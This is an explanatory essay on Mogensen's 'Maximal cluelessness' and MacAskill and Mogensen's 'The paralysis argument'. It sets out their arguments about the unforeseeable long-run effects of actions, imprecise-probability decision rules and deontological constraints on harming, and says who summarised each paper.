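# Mogensen's "Maximal cluelessness", MacAskill and Mogensen's "The paralysis argument", and their summaries

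## The problem of long-run effects, and who wrote the summaries

*Maximal cluelessness* and *The paralysis argument* are 2019 philosophy papers about the long-run effects of ordinary actions. Andreas Mogensen wrote the first alone and the second with William MacAskill. *Maximal cluelessness* is about donors who want to do as much good as possible. The distant consequences of a gift to charity probably outweigh the near ones, and nobody can foresee them, so Mogensen asks whether such donors have rational grounds for ranking one charity above another. *The paralysis argument* is about people who accept moral rules against harming others. Nearly everything anyone does eventually leads to harm for somebody, in ways nobody can foresee, so MacAskill and Mogensen ask whether these people are morally permitted to do much of anything.

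Both papers came out as working papers of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) at the University of Oxford, which opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. GPI used philosophy, economics and psychology to study how to do the most good from an impartial point of view. In 2021, *Maximal cluelessness* appeared in the *Philosophical Quarterly* and *The paralysis argument* appeared in *Philosophers' Imprint*.

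### Who wrote the summaries

Short summaries brought both arguments to general readers. GPI had begun producing its own summaries by November 2022, as JKM noted in *Mini summaries of GPI papers* (2022). JKM thought even these might be too long to attract many readers, and wrote much shorter ones of several GPI papers for people who lacked the time or desire to read academic work. Rhys Southan wrote GPI's *Summary: The paralysis argument*, according to its byline.

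GPI seems never to have issued a summary of *Maximal cluelessness*. Its final list of publications links to a summary of *The paralysis argument* but not to one of Mogensen's solo paper. Nicholas Kruus posted a summary in 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. The post belongs to a series of nine, *Global Priorities Institute Working Paper Summaries*, on papers that GPI had not summarised and, as far as Kruus knew, nobody else had either. Buhler (2025), in *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, credits the post to "Nicholas Kruus and Andreas Mogensen (2024)". Mogensen is probably named because the forum's convention allows the byline of a summary to include the original paper's author.

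Readers sometimes credit both pieces to Riley Harris, whom the Future of Life Institute lists under Oxford University. Harris did write summaries for GPI, but of other papers. Harris (2023), *Paper summary: Longtermist institutional reform*, covers a proposal by Tyler John and MacAskill for giving future generations a voice in government. Harris (2024), *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis*, covers David Thorstad's case against the idea that machine intelligence will suddenly far surpass ours, and GPI's copy names Harris in its opening lines. Posting on the forum as rileyharris, Harris also listed eight summaries then in progress. The list includes *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, *In defence of fanaticism* and *Doomsday rings twice*, but neither of the 2019 papers.

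In September 2023, *Announcing Million Year View* (rileyharris, 2023) introduced a blog that would summarise research relevant to effective altruism and the long-run future. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, recommended $65,000 for Harris's work on a blog about global priorities research. The planned topics for Million Year View included decision theory, so it may have a post on one of the two papers, but none has been found.

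The confusion may have started because Harris and Kruus summarised some of the same papers. Both summarised Thorstad's paper, and a reader's comment under the forum copy of Harris's *Summary* points to Kruus's earlier version. *In defence of fanaticism* also appears both on Harris's list and in Kruus's series. Someone who half remembered a forum summary of a GPI paper could easily credit it to the wrong person.

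### Longtermism

Both papers start from an idea about scale that GPI researchers did much to develop. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. In *Longtermist institutional reform*, John and MacAskill (2021) support this view by arguing that future generations will in all probability outnumber the present one by thousands or millions to one, so their combined interests matter enormously, and so does anything people can do now to put civilisation on a better course.

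Strong longtermism is the claim that effects on the long-run future are the most important feature of our options. Hilary Greaves, a philosopher who also worked at GPI, defended it with MacAskill in *The case for strong longtermism*, and JKM sets out the steps of the argument. If humanity has even a modest chance of surviving until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, or of settling space, the expected number of future lives is vast. Some conditions of the world, most obviously extinction, also tend to last once they come about. If people can make a good lasting condition more likely, or a bad one less likely, the effects of their actions extend across all those lives.

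A person may accept the first part of this case, that most of what is at stake lies in the far future, and still doubt the second, that anybody knows how to influence it for the better. Greaves and MacAskill do not think this doubt defeats strong longtermism, partly because people who are unsure how to help the future can pay for further research or invest money for later use. Thorstad's *The scope of longtermism* raises a different objection, that in most decisions the expected long-term benefits do not outweigh all the short-term effects. Mogensen's argument starts from the doubt about how to influence the far future.

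### Outcomes, promises and constraints

Whether the value of the long-run future gives anyone a *duty* to work for it depends on the kind of moral theory one holds.

Consequentialists think that outcomes alone make actions right or wrong. Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, then learns that the local food bank needs volunteers. A consequentialist would have him compare how things would go either way, counting the friend's annoyance and the damage to trust, and choose the option with the better overall outcome. Southan notes that if the best achievable outcomes are improvements to the long-run future, consequentialists must pursue them.

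Non-consequentialists think that outcomes matter but are not all that matters. They can say that the man's promise counts for something in itself, so he should carry boxes for his friend even if he would do slightly more good at the food bank. Many also think that morality should leave people some room for their own lives. On that view, a woman who believes that working for the long-run future is the best thing she could do is still permitted to teach the violin instead.

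A deontological constraint is a moral rule against doing certain things, such as harming or lying, even when doing them would bring about more good. Under a constraint against lying, for example, a fundraiser must not invent a dying patient, even if doing so would double donations to a good hospital. Few people treat such rules as absolute. Chappell (2023), in *The Cluelessness Objection*, describes moderate deontologists, who accept constraints but let sufficiently high stakes override them. This exception matters in *The paralysis argument*, where MacAskill and Mogensen argue that non-consequentialists have far less freedom about the long-run future than they think.

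### How a car journey changes who lives later

The far future is more of a puzzle if ordinary actions affect it, and Greaves argued in her 2016 paper *Cluelessness* that they do. Her example of a short drive has become the standard one.

When someone drives to buy groceries, the trip speeds up or delays other drivers, perhaps by only a few seconds, and they in turn slightly alter the day of the people they meet. Eventually this changes when some couple conceives a child, and a different sperm fertilises the egg. Who the child is depends on which sperm meets which egg, a point that Southan takes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), so the couple has a different child from the one they would have had if the shopper had stayed at home. That child's life then alters the timing of further conceptions. After enough generations, the populations with and without the grocery trip have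 few or no members in common.

These are indirect effects, meaning the later consequences of an act beyond its intended or immediate ones, including who comes to exist. Even if these effects cancel out on average, because a different set of people need not be a better or worse set, the two futures can still differ greatly in total value. Suppose each future holds $N$ lives, and the value of each life varies independently around the same average with standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between the two totals then has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2N}$. For ten billion lives that is roughly 140,000 times $\sigma$, far more than the groceries were worth. Assuming independence understates the difference, because one person can ruin or improve the lives of millions. As Chappell says, a trivial choice today may bring one genocidal dictator into existence thousands of years from now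 and prevent another.

The actual long-run consequences of a drive to the shops are probably enormous, and nobody has any idea whether they are good or bad.

### Simple and complex cluelessness

Cluelessness is being unable to tell whether the total consequences of one act are better than those of another. James Lenman turned it into an objection to consequentialism in 2000. In one of his cases, a doctor many centuries ago saves the life of a pregnant woman who turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. If the rightness of an act depends on all its consequences, and nearly all of them are hidden, then consequentialists never know what they ought to do. Lenman thinks an adequate moral theory has to be able to guide action.

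The usual answer is that people should go by *expected* value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A 10% chance of saving a million lives has an expected value of 100,000 lives saved, so it beats saving one life for certain even though it will probably save nobody. When someone compares two acts, the expected difference between them splits into two parts,

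$$E[\text{difference}] = E[N] + E[L],$$

where $N$ now stands for the difference in their near, foreseeable effects and $L$ for the difference in their long-run effects. What matters for the choice is the expectation of $L$, and that can be zero even when the actual value of $L$ is certain to be gigantic.

Greaves argues that in many cases the expected difference between two acts' unforeseeable effects is zero. In these cases of simple cluelessness, there is no reason to expect either act's effects to be better. For every story in which the grocery trip leads to a distant massacre, there is an equally credible one in which staying at home does. Lenman had objected that this reasoning needs a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities one cannot tell apart, and that such principles are controversial. Greaves grants that a fully general principle may have problems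 but thinks a restricted one is clearly justified here. This seems right, since we have no reason to think that saving a stranger's life is more likely to cause a genocide in the year 5000 than to prevent one.

When $E[L]$ is zero, the choice depends on $E[N]$, and the reason to save a life is as strong as it seemed. Lenman calls that reason a "drop in the ocean" compared with the hidden stakes. Chappell replies that the strength of a reason depends on the size of the drop itself, not on its size relative to the ocean.

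Greaves's second category, complex cluelessness, is harder. Here there are specific reasons to expect good long-run effects from an act and specific reasons to expect bad ones, with no clear way to weigh them. Chappell's example is preventing children's deaths from malaria. Suppose that this tends to leave the world with a lastingly larger population. There are reasons to welcome that and reasons, such as overpopulation, to regret it. The effect is systematic, unlike the scrambling of conceptions by a car journey, and the doubt is about whether it is good. The situation lacks the symmetry of the grocery trip, so we have no justification for setting the chance that a larger population is better at exactly one half. Because the stakes are as large as the whole future, even a small departure from one half makes $E[L]$ much larger in magnitude than $E[N]$, and the direction of that departure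 determines the sign of the total.

Chappell puts the burden of proof on the sceptic. He argues that saving a child has an expected value of one life saved until somebody shows how to revise that figure, and that giving up on an estimate is no improvement. This argument works better against wholly hidden consequences, which by definition give nobody a reason for anything, than it does for malaria and population, where some of the considerations on both sides are known. A donor can find some of these persuasive and still not know what they add up to. Chappell concedes that it is less obvious in such a case that one may ignore the long run, though he would keep the initial judgement until there is a better one.

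Mogensen thinks that much charitable giving is like the malaria case. In *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), he concludes that there is no compelling theory of rational choice that gives serious weight to the long-run future, fully reflects the depth of our uncertainty, and still supports the priorities effective altruists usually recommend.

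## The 2019 argument that we cannot rank charities by their total effects

Mogensen builds his argument around a choice between two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to critically ill children in the United States, at an average cost of about $7,500. For one wish in 2013, a boy who had been treated for leukaemia spent a day as Batman's sidekick in San Francisco. The day cost the city about $105,000, which two philanthropists covered. The Against Malaria Foundation funds insecticide-treated bed nets in sub-Saharan Africa, at about $4.50 each. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that the Against Malaria Foundation saves the life of a child under five for a little under $4,500.

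The philosopher Peter Singer uses the Batman story to show that effective altruists would give differently, because they know that saving a life is better than making a wish come true. Theron Pummer and Joe Horton argue that people who choose to give must pick the charity that helps most, even if they had no duty to give, unless they have a special tie to another charity. Mogensen doubts that we can tell from GiveWell's figures which charity does more good overall, though he does not dispute the figures themselves.

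The donor in his argument wants only to do as much good as possible, counting everyone equally. The argument goes like this:

1. Almost all of the difference in expected value between the two gifts comes from their indirect effects on the long-run future.
2. The evidence about those effects is too thin and conflicting to justify one exact probability for each possibility.
3. A set of probability functions therefore represents a rational donor's beliefs better than a single function does.
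4. On at least one function in the set, giving to Make-A-Wish has the higher expected value.
5. We cannot rule out the maximality rule, on which a gift is permissible unless some alternative has higher expected value on every function in the set.
6. So, for all we know, the donor need not prefer the Against Malaria Foundation to Make-A-Wish.

The donor need not prefer Make-A-Wish either.

### The long-run effects of bed nets

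To show that this is a case of complex cluelessness, Mogensen looks for effects of bed nets that give specific reasons for hope and for worry.

He starts with population. When more children survive, we would expect the population to grow, and falling death rates probably explain most of the world's population growth since the seventeenth century. But parents who expect their children to survive may also have fewer of them. The Gates Foundation holds that preventing child deaths now will make populations smaller. Some studies find that lower fertility offsets the lives saved, and others find that births fall by less than one for each death averted. The studies use cross-country comparisons, panel data or natural experiments, and each method has weaknesses, so it is hard to draw a firm conclusion.

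Even if a donor knew whether the population would rise or fall, they would still have to decide whether that was good. The famines and shortages that writers predicted in the 1960s and 1970s mostly didn't happen, but a British parliamentary group warned in 2007 that population growth was putting development goals out of reach. More people also put more pressure on wild species. On the other hand, larger populations have historically produced more inventions, and there are strong arguments that an additional life worth living is good in itself.

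Donations may also have political effects. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves describes Emily Clough's worry that when foreigners pay for health services, governments in poor countries become less inclined to provide them and citizens less inclined to demand them. Better child health may speed up economic growth, though the evidence is also mixed.

All of these could slightly change the risk of human extinction, and a slight change can be enough to outweigh the good of saving a life. Mogensen cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that, if value is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives, lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. This implies about $10^8 / 10^{-8} = 10^{16}$ future lives. A gift that saves one child therefore has a bad expected effect if it raises the probability of extinction by more than one in $10^{16}$, and no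 study could detect a change that small.

### Sets of probability functions

A donor might answer that we can still choose by expected value, which Mogensen calls the Naïve Response. He thinks that assigning an exact probability to each possibility would radically understate how little we know.

An example from Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) illustrates this complaint. A stranger in the street takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems wrong to assign a probability of 54%, or any other exact figure, to the next item being toothpaste. More computing power would not help, because the problem is with the evidence. One might instead give a range, such as 10% to 80%.

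A set of probability functions extends this idea to all of a person's beliefs at once. Each function $Pr$ in the set $R$ assigns an exact probability to every proposition, and the person's confidence in a proposition $p$ is the whole collection of values

$$R(p) = \{Pr(p) : Pr \in R\}.$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee, with each function representing one member's opinion. The members nearly agree where the evidence is good, but they disagree widely about how bed nets affect the world in the year 3000.

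The argument requires at least one probability function in the set on which Make-A-Wish comes out ahead, and Mogensen admits that he cannot prove there is one. He cites a counterexample by James Joyce to the general principle that the set should cover every chance the evidence leaves open. Someone draws a coin at random from an urn in which every coin biased towards heads is matched by another equally biased towards tails. The coin's bias could be anything, yet you should be exactly 50% confident that it will land heads. People also cannot always tell what their evidence is, so they may be unable to check which functions belong in their set.

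Mogensen therefore relies on intuition, and says that the burden of proof falls on anyone who denies that our uncertainty is this wide. This is the least secure part of the argument, though it requires only a modest assumption. If Bostrom's estimate is even roughly right, Make-A-Wish can have the higher expected value under a probability function that makes extinction only very slightly more likely after a gift of bed nets.

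### The maximality rule

With one probability function, a rational donor maximises expected value. With a set, the functions can rank the gifts differently, and the donor needs another rule. Write $EV_{Pr}(a)$ for the expected value of act $a$ on function $Pr$. Under the maximality rule, a person prefers $a$ to $b$ if and only if

$$EV_{Pr}(a) > EV_{Pr}(b) \quad \text{for every } Pr \in R,$$

and an act is permissible if and only if the person prefers no available alternative to it.

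Suppose, with invented numbers, that the donor's set contains two functions. On one, the malaria charity scores 10 and Make-A-Wish scores 1. On the other, the malaria charity scores −5 and Make-A-Wish still scores 1. Neither gift is better on both functions, so the rule permits either.

Having no preference does not mean the donor considers the gifts equally good. If they were equally good, any small improvement to one would make the donor prefer it. But if Make-A-Wish's score rises from 1 to 1.1 on both functions, the donor still has no preference, because the malaria charity still scores higher on one function and lower on the other. Mogensen considers this the rule's main attraction, since it avoids assigning people preferences that their beliefs don't support.

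Greaves calls the maximality rule the "liberal criterion", but Mogensen uses "liberal" for a different rule.

### Two rival rules

The liberal rule, in Mogensen's sense, permits an act only if it has the highest expected value on at least one function in the set. The Γ-maximin rule scores each act by its lowest expected value on any function in the set, and requires the act with the highest score.

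A coin example from Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, separates the three rules. All you know about the coin is that its probability of landing heads is between 28% and 70%. Four of the bets on offer are:

| Bet | Gain if heads | Gain if tails | Expected gain at 28% | Expected gain at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads bet | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
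| Tails bet | 0 | 4 | 2.88 | 1.20 |
| Mixed bet | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| Sure gain | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

Maximality permits all four bets, because no bet beats another across the whole range. The liberal rule forbids the sure gain, because there is no probability of heads at which the sure gain is best. The tails bet is best below 40%, the mixed bet from 40% to two thirds, and the heads bet above that. Γ-maximin requires the sure gain, because its worst case of 2.35 is better than any other bet's.

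Mogensen concedes that it looks odd for maximality to permit an act that is best on none of the functions, but he has two complaints against the liberal rule. One concerns an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. To avoid bets with unknown odds, many people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability function makes both choices better, since the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the reverse. Mogensen says that maximality allows this pattern and the liberal rule does not. It is hard to see why, since the two rules always agree when there are only two options, as he notes later in the paper. The liberal rule therefore also permits each of these choices when a person makes them one at a time.

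His other, stronger complaint is that whether one act is preferable to another should not depend on what else is available. In the coin example, the liberal rule permits choosing the sure gain over any one of the other bets, but forbids it when all three are available, even though neither of the other bets is better across the range. Bradley also argues for maximality over the liberal rule in *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*. One condition Bradley discusses is that if you would choose steak over fish and steak over chicken, you should still choose steak when all three are on the menu.

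Mogensen objects to Γ-maximin on the grounds that rationality may permit such pessimism but surely does not require it. The rule also has strange results when people can learn things. Someone may be sure that they will prefer $a$ to $b$ once they learn the answer to a question, whatever the answer is, and yet not prefer $a$ now. In some cases the rule even requires people to pay to avoid free information. It would not justify giving to the bed net charity either. In the illustration with two functions, the malaria charity's worst score is −5 and Make-A-Wish's is 1, so Γ-maximin requires the donor to give to Make-A-Wish.

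Mogensen knows of no rule that is better than maximality all things considered, and infers that we should not draw conclusions that conflict with it. If maximality might be correct, nobody can justifiably insist that an impartial donor must choose the bed nets, but it does not follow that the donor is free to choose either charity.

### Elga's two bets

The best-known objection to rules like maximality comes from Elga. Let $H$ be the proposition that it will rain tomorrow, and suppose that your probability for $H$ is the whole range from 10% to 80%. Someone offers you two bets, one straight after the other:

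- **Bet A:** you lose $10 if $H$ is true and win $15 if it is false.
- **Bet B:** you win $15 if $H$ is true and lose $10 if it is false.

You know in advance that both offers are coming, you care only about money, and you will learn nothing about the weather in between. If you take both bets, you win one and lose the other, so you gain $5 whatever happens.

If the probability of rain is $p$, Bet A has an expected value of $15 - 25p$ dollars and Bet B has an expected value of $25p - 10$ dollars. At 10%, Bet A is worth $12.50 and Bet B is worth −$7.50. At 80%, Bet A is worth −$5 and Bet B is worth $10. Declining a bet is worth $0. So when Bet A is offered, neither taking it nor declining it is better on every probability function, and maximality permits you to decline. The same holds for Bet B. You may therefore decline both and get nothing, although taking both would have guaranteed you $5.

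The problem comes from deciding on the bets one at a time. If you had to choose a plan for both at the start, maximality would forbid declining both, because taking both is $5 better on every probability function.

Mogensen accepts that this is a drawback. He replies that to call the person irrational, we have to give up the principle that a sequence of acts is rational whenever each act in it is. A defender of maximality can do that and say that each refusal was permissible but the pair was not. The liberal rule has the same problem. Γ-maximin avoids it if you think ahead. After taking Bet A, you would compare a worst case of −$5 with a certain $5 and take Bet B as well. After declining Bet A, you would decline Bet B, because its worst case is −$7.50. You foresee this, so you take Bet A.

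Elga had already rejected the idea of judging the sequence separately. In his example, Sally, who cares only about money, is deciding whether to take Bet B. In one case she has already turned down Bet A, and in another nobody offered it to her. Her beliefs about the rain and what she stands to win or lose from Bet B are the same in both cases, so Elga argues that refusing it can't be irrational in one and not in the other. He concludes that perfectly rational people have exact probabilities.

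Bradley and Steele (2014) dispute this in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, arguing that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler also finds Elga's argument unconvincing.

If Elga is right, Mogensen's argument has a problem beyond its choice of rule, because a rational donor would have a single probability function rather than a set of them. Expected value would then rank the two charities for each donor. But Elga does not say that everyone with the same evidence must have the same function. Two rational donors could look at the same studies of bed nets and rank the charities in opposite orders, so his conclusion does not guarantee that a donor's ranking would favour the bed nets.

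### Other charities and the long-run future

Real donors have more than two options, and an extra option can change what maximality permits. Suppose a third charity scores 8 on the first function in the illustration and 2 on the second. It scores higher than Make-A-Wish on both, so the donor may no longer give to Make-A-Wish. The malaria charity remains permissible because its score of 10 on the first function is higher than the third charity's.

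Mogensen conjectures that GiveWell's other top charities do not play this role. They too improve the health and well-being of very poor people, and nobody knows whether doing so raises or lowers the risk of extinction.

The choice between maximality and the liberal rule matters more once there are several charities. If a function counts against bed nets because they lead to harmful population growth, then family planning should do very well on it, and better than a child's day out as a superhero. With more invented numbers:

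| Gift | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 10 | −5 |
| Make-A-Wish | 1 | 1 |
| Family planning | −5 | 10 |

The liberal rule forbids giving to Make-A-Wish because it is best on neither function, while maximality permits it because no single alternative beats it on both. An effective altruist could therefore avoid part of Mogensen's conclusion by adopting the liberal rule, though the rule would still not single out the bed nets. Mogensen doubts that we can rely on even this, because many sensible-looking programmes have done nothing or made things worse, and it is not obvious that any family planning programme has strong enough evidence both that it works and that it has no harmful side effects.

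Someone who thinks the long-run future matters most might give up on bed nets and try to influence that future directly, for example by spreading awareness of the dangers of synthetic biology or artificial intelligence. Mogensen is sceptical that rationality requires this either. We have no good evidence that such efforts achieve their ultimate aims, and we will not get any soon, because the results unfold over periods far too long to observe. We therefore have to rely on intuitive guesses, which have a poor record in areas where people can check them.

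Weak evidence about how well a project works is not quite enough to make it optional under maximality. Suppose that, on every function in a donor's set, the project reduces the risk of extinction by more than a gift of bed nets does, and human survival is good. The donor would then have to prefer the project to the bed nets, even if the size of the benefit varied a millionfold between functions. To avoid this conclusion, the set must include a function on which the project backfires, bed nets do more for the long run, or survival is bad. Mogensen does not try to show that the set includes such a function for any particular project. He says that the comparison needs further study, and his scepticism about these projects is a starting presumption.

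### Why Mogensen still leans towards the usual priorities

Despite his argument, Mogensen says he is inclined to believe the orthodox effective altruist conclusions. He does not insist that maximality is correct, but he knows of no satisfactory theory of rational choice with which to defend those conclusions.

Mogensen points out that philosophers often believe things without being able to answer the sceptical arguments against them. Most people who cannot show that they aren't dreaming still believe they are awake, and it may be reasonable to keep believing in the usual priorities in the same way. But this only helps people who already find those priorities convincing, and Mogensen says that those who doubted them from the start will not share his conviction.

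## The argument that constraints on harming require us to do almost nothing

The donor in *Maximal cluelessness* cares only about results. People who accept constraints against harming have a different problem, even in cases that don't trouble a consequentialist. For a consequentialist, the hidden effects of a trip to the shops cancel out in expectation, but they don't cancel for someone who gives more weight to a death they cause than to a death they prevent.

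Wiblin and Harris (2020) (the producer Keiran Harris, not Riley Harris) describe a box of dice that pays you $10 each time you shake it. An even roll saves somebody's life, and an odd roll kills somebody else. The case introduces *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*, a podcast interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that MacAskill co-founded. A committed consequentialist might take the money. Most people think you should leave the box alone, because the chance of saving one person doesn't make up for the chance of killing another.

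In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) call their version the Dice of Fortuna and offer only $1. A roll below the average saves a life, and any other roll kills someone. With two ordinary dice, 21 of the 36 possible rolls would kill, so a consequentialist should refuse too. The even-odd version therefore makes the point better.

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that driving to the supermarket is very much like shaking the box. A drive can change which children people conceive, which leads to some fatal accidents and prevents others. They think the accidents on each side could number in the thousands and perhaps the millions. Not every drive changes a conception, but the argument needs only a significant risk that it will. In the paper, they estimate that you have probably changed a conception once you have affected 700,000 days of other people's lives. MacAskill said 70,000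 in the interview, and the introduction to it gives 7,500. Someone who lives for 30,000 days and has two children takes part in a conception about once every 15,000 days, so the lower figures look closer.

### The premises

The argument goes like this:

1. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing equal harm.
2. Reasons against doing harm are also stronger than reasons to give benefits of the same size.
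3. Reasons to give a benefit are not much stronger, if at all, than reasons to let someone get the same benefit in another way.
4. Almost everything we do has indirect effects that matter far more than the foreseeable ones.
5. We have no reason to expect the benefits among these effects to outweigh the harms.
6. If we stay still, we merely allow what follows.
7. So we should do as little as possible.

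A case from Philippa Foot, which MacAskill and Mogensen call Rescue, supports the first two premises. You are driving to save five people from the incoming tide, and the only quick route is a narrow path with someone on it who can't get out of your way. Most people think you must not drive on. The distinction between doing and allowing explains why killing one person can be worse than letting five die. But Shelly Kagan noticed that driving on also *saves* five people. We also need the harm-benefit asymmetry to explain why this doesn't justify the killing.

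MacAskill and Mogensen reject the matching rule one might expect for benefits, on which doing good is better than allowing good by as much as doing harm is worse than allowing it. Under that rule, the extra weight on benefits could offset the extra weight on harms. In their counterexample, you have a single vial of medicine. You can use it to save one person, or let somebody else use it to save five people whom you can't reach. Clearly you should let the other person save the five, but the matching rule would require you to save the one yourself.

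To apply this to uncertain outcomes, MacAskill and Mogensen borrow a method from Seth Lazar. You score each possible outcome by how strongly your moral reasons favour it, including reasons about who did what, and then weight the scores by probability. This works like expected value, except that the scores already reflect the constraint on harming.

The argument counts against foreseeably good deeds, such as saving a life, as well as against shopping. If you save a child's life, you are indirectly responsible for everything the child goes on to do, and for the children and grandchildren who follow.

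MacAskill and Mogensen treat the argument as a reason to reject something in its premises. They mention the Jain ideal of *sallekhana*, which involves sitting motionless until you starve, but they don't want anyone to act on the conclusion. MacAskill recalls, however, that one member of a journal's editorial board accepted the conclusion and asked why it was supposed to be absurd.

In *Chaos and Constraints*, Nye (2014) had already used chaos theory to reach a similar result. Nye argues that even a hermit who tends a garden and spends the rest of his time curled up will cause distant deaths, and concludes that there are no constraints on harming. MacAskill and Mogensen think chaos theory is a distraction and rely mainly on the facts about conception.

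### An illustration with numbers

Suppose that an act causes $N$ deaths and prevents $N$ others. A death you prevent counts for 1, and a death you cause counts for $k$, which is more than 1. The act then scores

$$N - kN = -(k-1)N.$$

If you stay still, equal numbers of deaths and lucky escapes happen anyway, but you only allow them. Allowed deaths and allowed escapes each have a weight of 1, so they cancel out and staying still scores zero.

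In Rescue, killing one person to save five is wrong only if $k$ is more than 5. If $k$ is 10 and $N$ is 1,000, the act scores −9,000, or −8,999 if you also save a child from malaria along the way. To do at least as well as staying still, the act needs extra benefits worth $(k-1)N$, or 9,000 lives. Under the matching rule for benefits, each death you prevent would also count for 10 and the act would score zero, so the argument depends on the case of the medicine.

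### The way out through the long-run future

Ordinary good deeds can't produce thousands of extra lives' worth of benefit, but work on the long-run future might. If someone tries to prevent an engineered pandemic, the benefit they seek is long-term, like the harms it is weighed against. MacAskill and Mogensen conclude that non-consequentialists can escape paralysis this way, but only if they devote their whole lives to it: "your every motion must be at the service of posterity."

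Consequentialists who think it good to add happy lives already face a similar demand. Non-consequentialists, who often reject consequentialism for asking too much of people, could no longer raise that objection. This doesn't worry MacAskill and Mogensen, who never found the objection persuasive.

In the illustration, the escape works if the harms are limited. If $N$ is a million, the act needs extra benefits worth nine million lives. By Bostrom's estimate, even a tiny cut in the risk of extinction is worth more than that.

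But the act also affects who lives throughout the future. Suppose that the future holds $10^{16}$ lives, as Bostrom's estimate implies, and that the act causes early deaths for 1% of those people and prevents them for another 1%. Then $N$ is $10^{14}$, and the extra benefits have to be worth $9 \times 10^{14}$ lives, or 9% of all future lives. A single person would have to lower the risk of extinction by nine percentage points, which nobody can expect to do. Work against extinction also makes later wars and murders possible, and these may count among the harms it causes, at ten times the weight of a benefit. MacAskill and Mogensen show that the benefits of such work can be on the same scale as the harms, but this isn't enough if the harm-benefit asymmetry is strong.

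MacAskill seemed less attached to this solution in the interview, a few months after the working paper. He said non-consequentialists should probably revise their account of acts and omissions or accept a principle about risk, but he himself thought the rational response was to give up the harm-benefit asymmetry.

### Attempts to exclude the distant harms

Most of the harm comes about through other people's free choices. For example, a driver who exists because of your trip might look away from the road and hit a cyclist. Warren Quinn suggested that the doctrine of doing and allowing might not cover harms that result more directly from someone else's wrongdoing. MacAskill and Mogensen reply with the case of an arms trader who could sell weapons to a dictator. The trader knows that the dictator will use them on civilians, and that a competitor will make the sale if the trader doesn't. It still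 seems wrong to sell. Refusing saves nobody, so the objection must be to the trader's own part in the killing. But the trader knows what the dictator intends, while you know nothing about the careless driver. The case shows only that another person's choice doesn't always excuse you.

A long and complicated causal chain doesn't seem to be an excuse either. On Fiona Woollard's theory, an agent does harm only if every link between the behaviour and the harm meets certain conditions, and in a long chain at least one link will probably fail to meet them. MacAskill and Mogensen counter with a magician's box that contains millions of unknown mechanisms. If you press the button, something will happen inside the box and a person in the front row will die. Anyone who presses it has plainly killed that person. Nye adds a case in which you can save five people from drowning either by crushing one person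 directly or by crushing four through an elaborate machine. If the constraint covered only direct harm, you would have to kill the four.

Lenman thinks that people can normally ignore effects that even an ideally conscientious person could not foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that "foresee" can't mean knowing for certain, because then reckless driving would be permissible. We also can't ignore every outcome below some fixed probability. Suppose that pressing a button gives you a modest benefit and has a chance of killing one person that is just small enough to ignore. If you then learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people, surely you should reconsider. The size of a harm has to count along with its probability, as it does in Lazar's method. MacAskill also points out that once you have heard the argument, you *do* foresee that your actions will kill somebody, even though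 you don't know whom, like a person who leaves a bomb in a forest.

Richard Chappell (2021), in *The Paralysis of Deontology?*, credits David O'Brien with suggesting another way to limit the constraint, which is to apply it only to harms that we intend or use as a means. This follows the doctrine of double effect, which treats intended harm as harder to justify than harm we merely foresee. A shopper doesn't intend anyone's death, but neither does the driver in Rescue, so this constraint would not forbid running over the person on the path. Nye illustrates the problem with a choice between taking one healthy person's organs to save five and running over four people to bring the five their medicine. If the constraint covers only intended harm, you should run over the four.

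Chappell suspects that our intuitions about constraints mostly respond to how noticeable a harm is. We recoil from hurting someone we can see or touch, but feel little about harming an unknown person in the distant future. This would explain why the paralysis argument seems absurd, but it doesn't help non-consequentialists. If a harm's being noticeable is a poor reason to give it more weight, the constraint looks doubtful for nearby victims too.

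### Whether anyone's risk goes up

The bomb in the forest only threatens people, while the drive to the shops is as likely to save any given person as to kill them. If you could ask everyone beforehand, nobody would have a reason to object to the drive, and you would benefit by getting your groceries. Economists call this an *ex ante* Pareto improvement, meaning that at the time of the choice somebody expects to gain and nobody expects to lose. MacAskill said in the interview that the most promising reply appeals to this fact.

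MacAskill and Mogensen reject the principle that we may do anything that gives everyone good prospects, using an example from Frances Kamm. A town can buy an ambulance with a computer that will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save more patients on board. Everyone is equally likely to be the pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance makes everyone safer, but MacAskill and Mogensen think the town still may not use it. One might answer that the computer stands in for a human driver, who would not be allowed to run anyone over. They reply that using the ambulance would be just as wrong if the law required all vehicles to drive themselves. In the interview, MacAskill said the principle would also permit a lottery that kills people at random and uses each person's organs to save five others.

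Charlotte Unruh defends a reply of this kind in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023). Unruh holds that when behaviour raises nobody's risk of suffering harm, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. If we apply this to the illustration and treat the harms and benefits as cancelling out, the trip to the shops and staying still both score zero.

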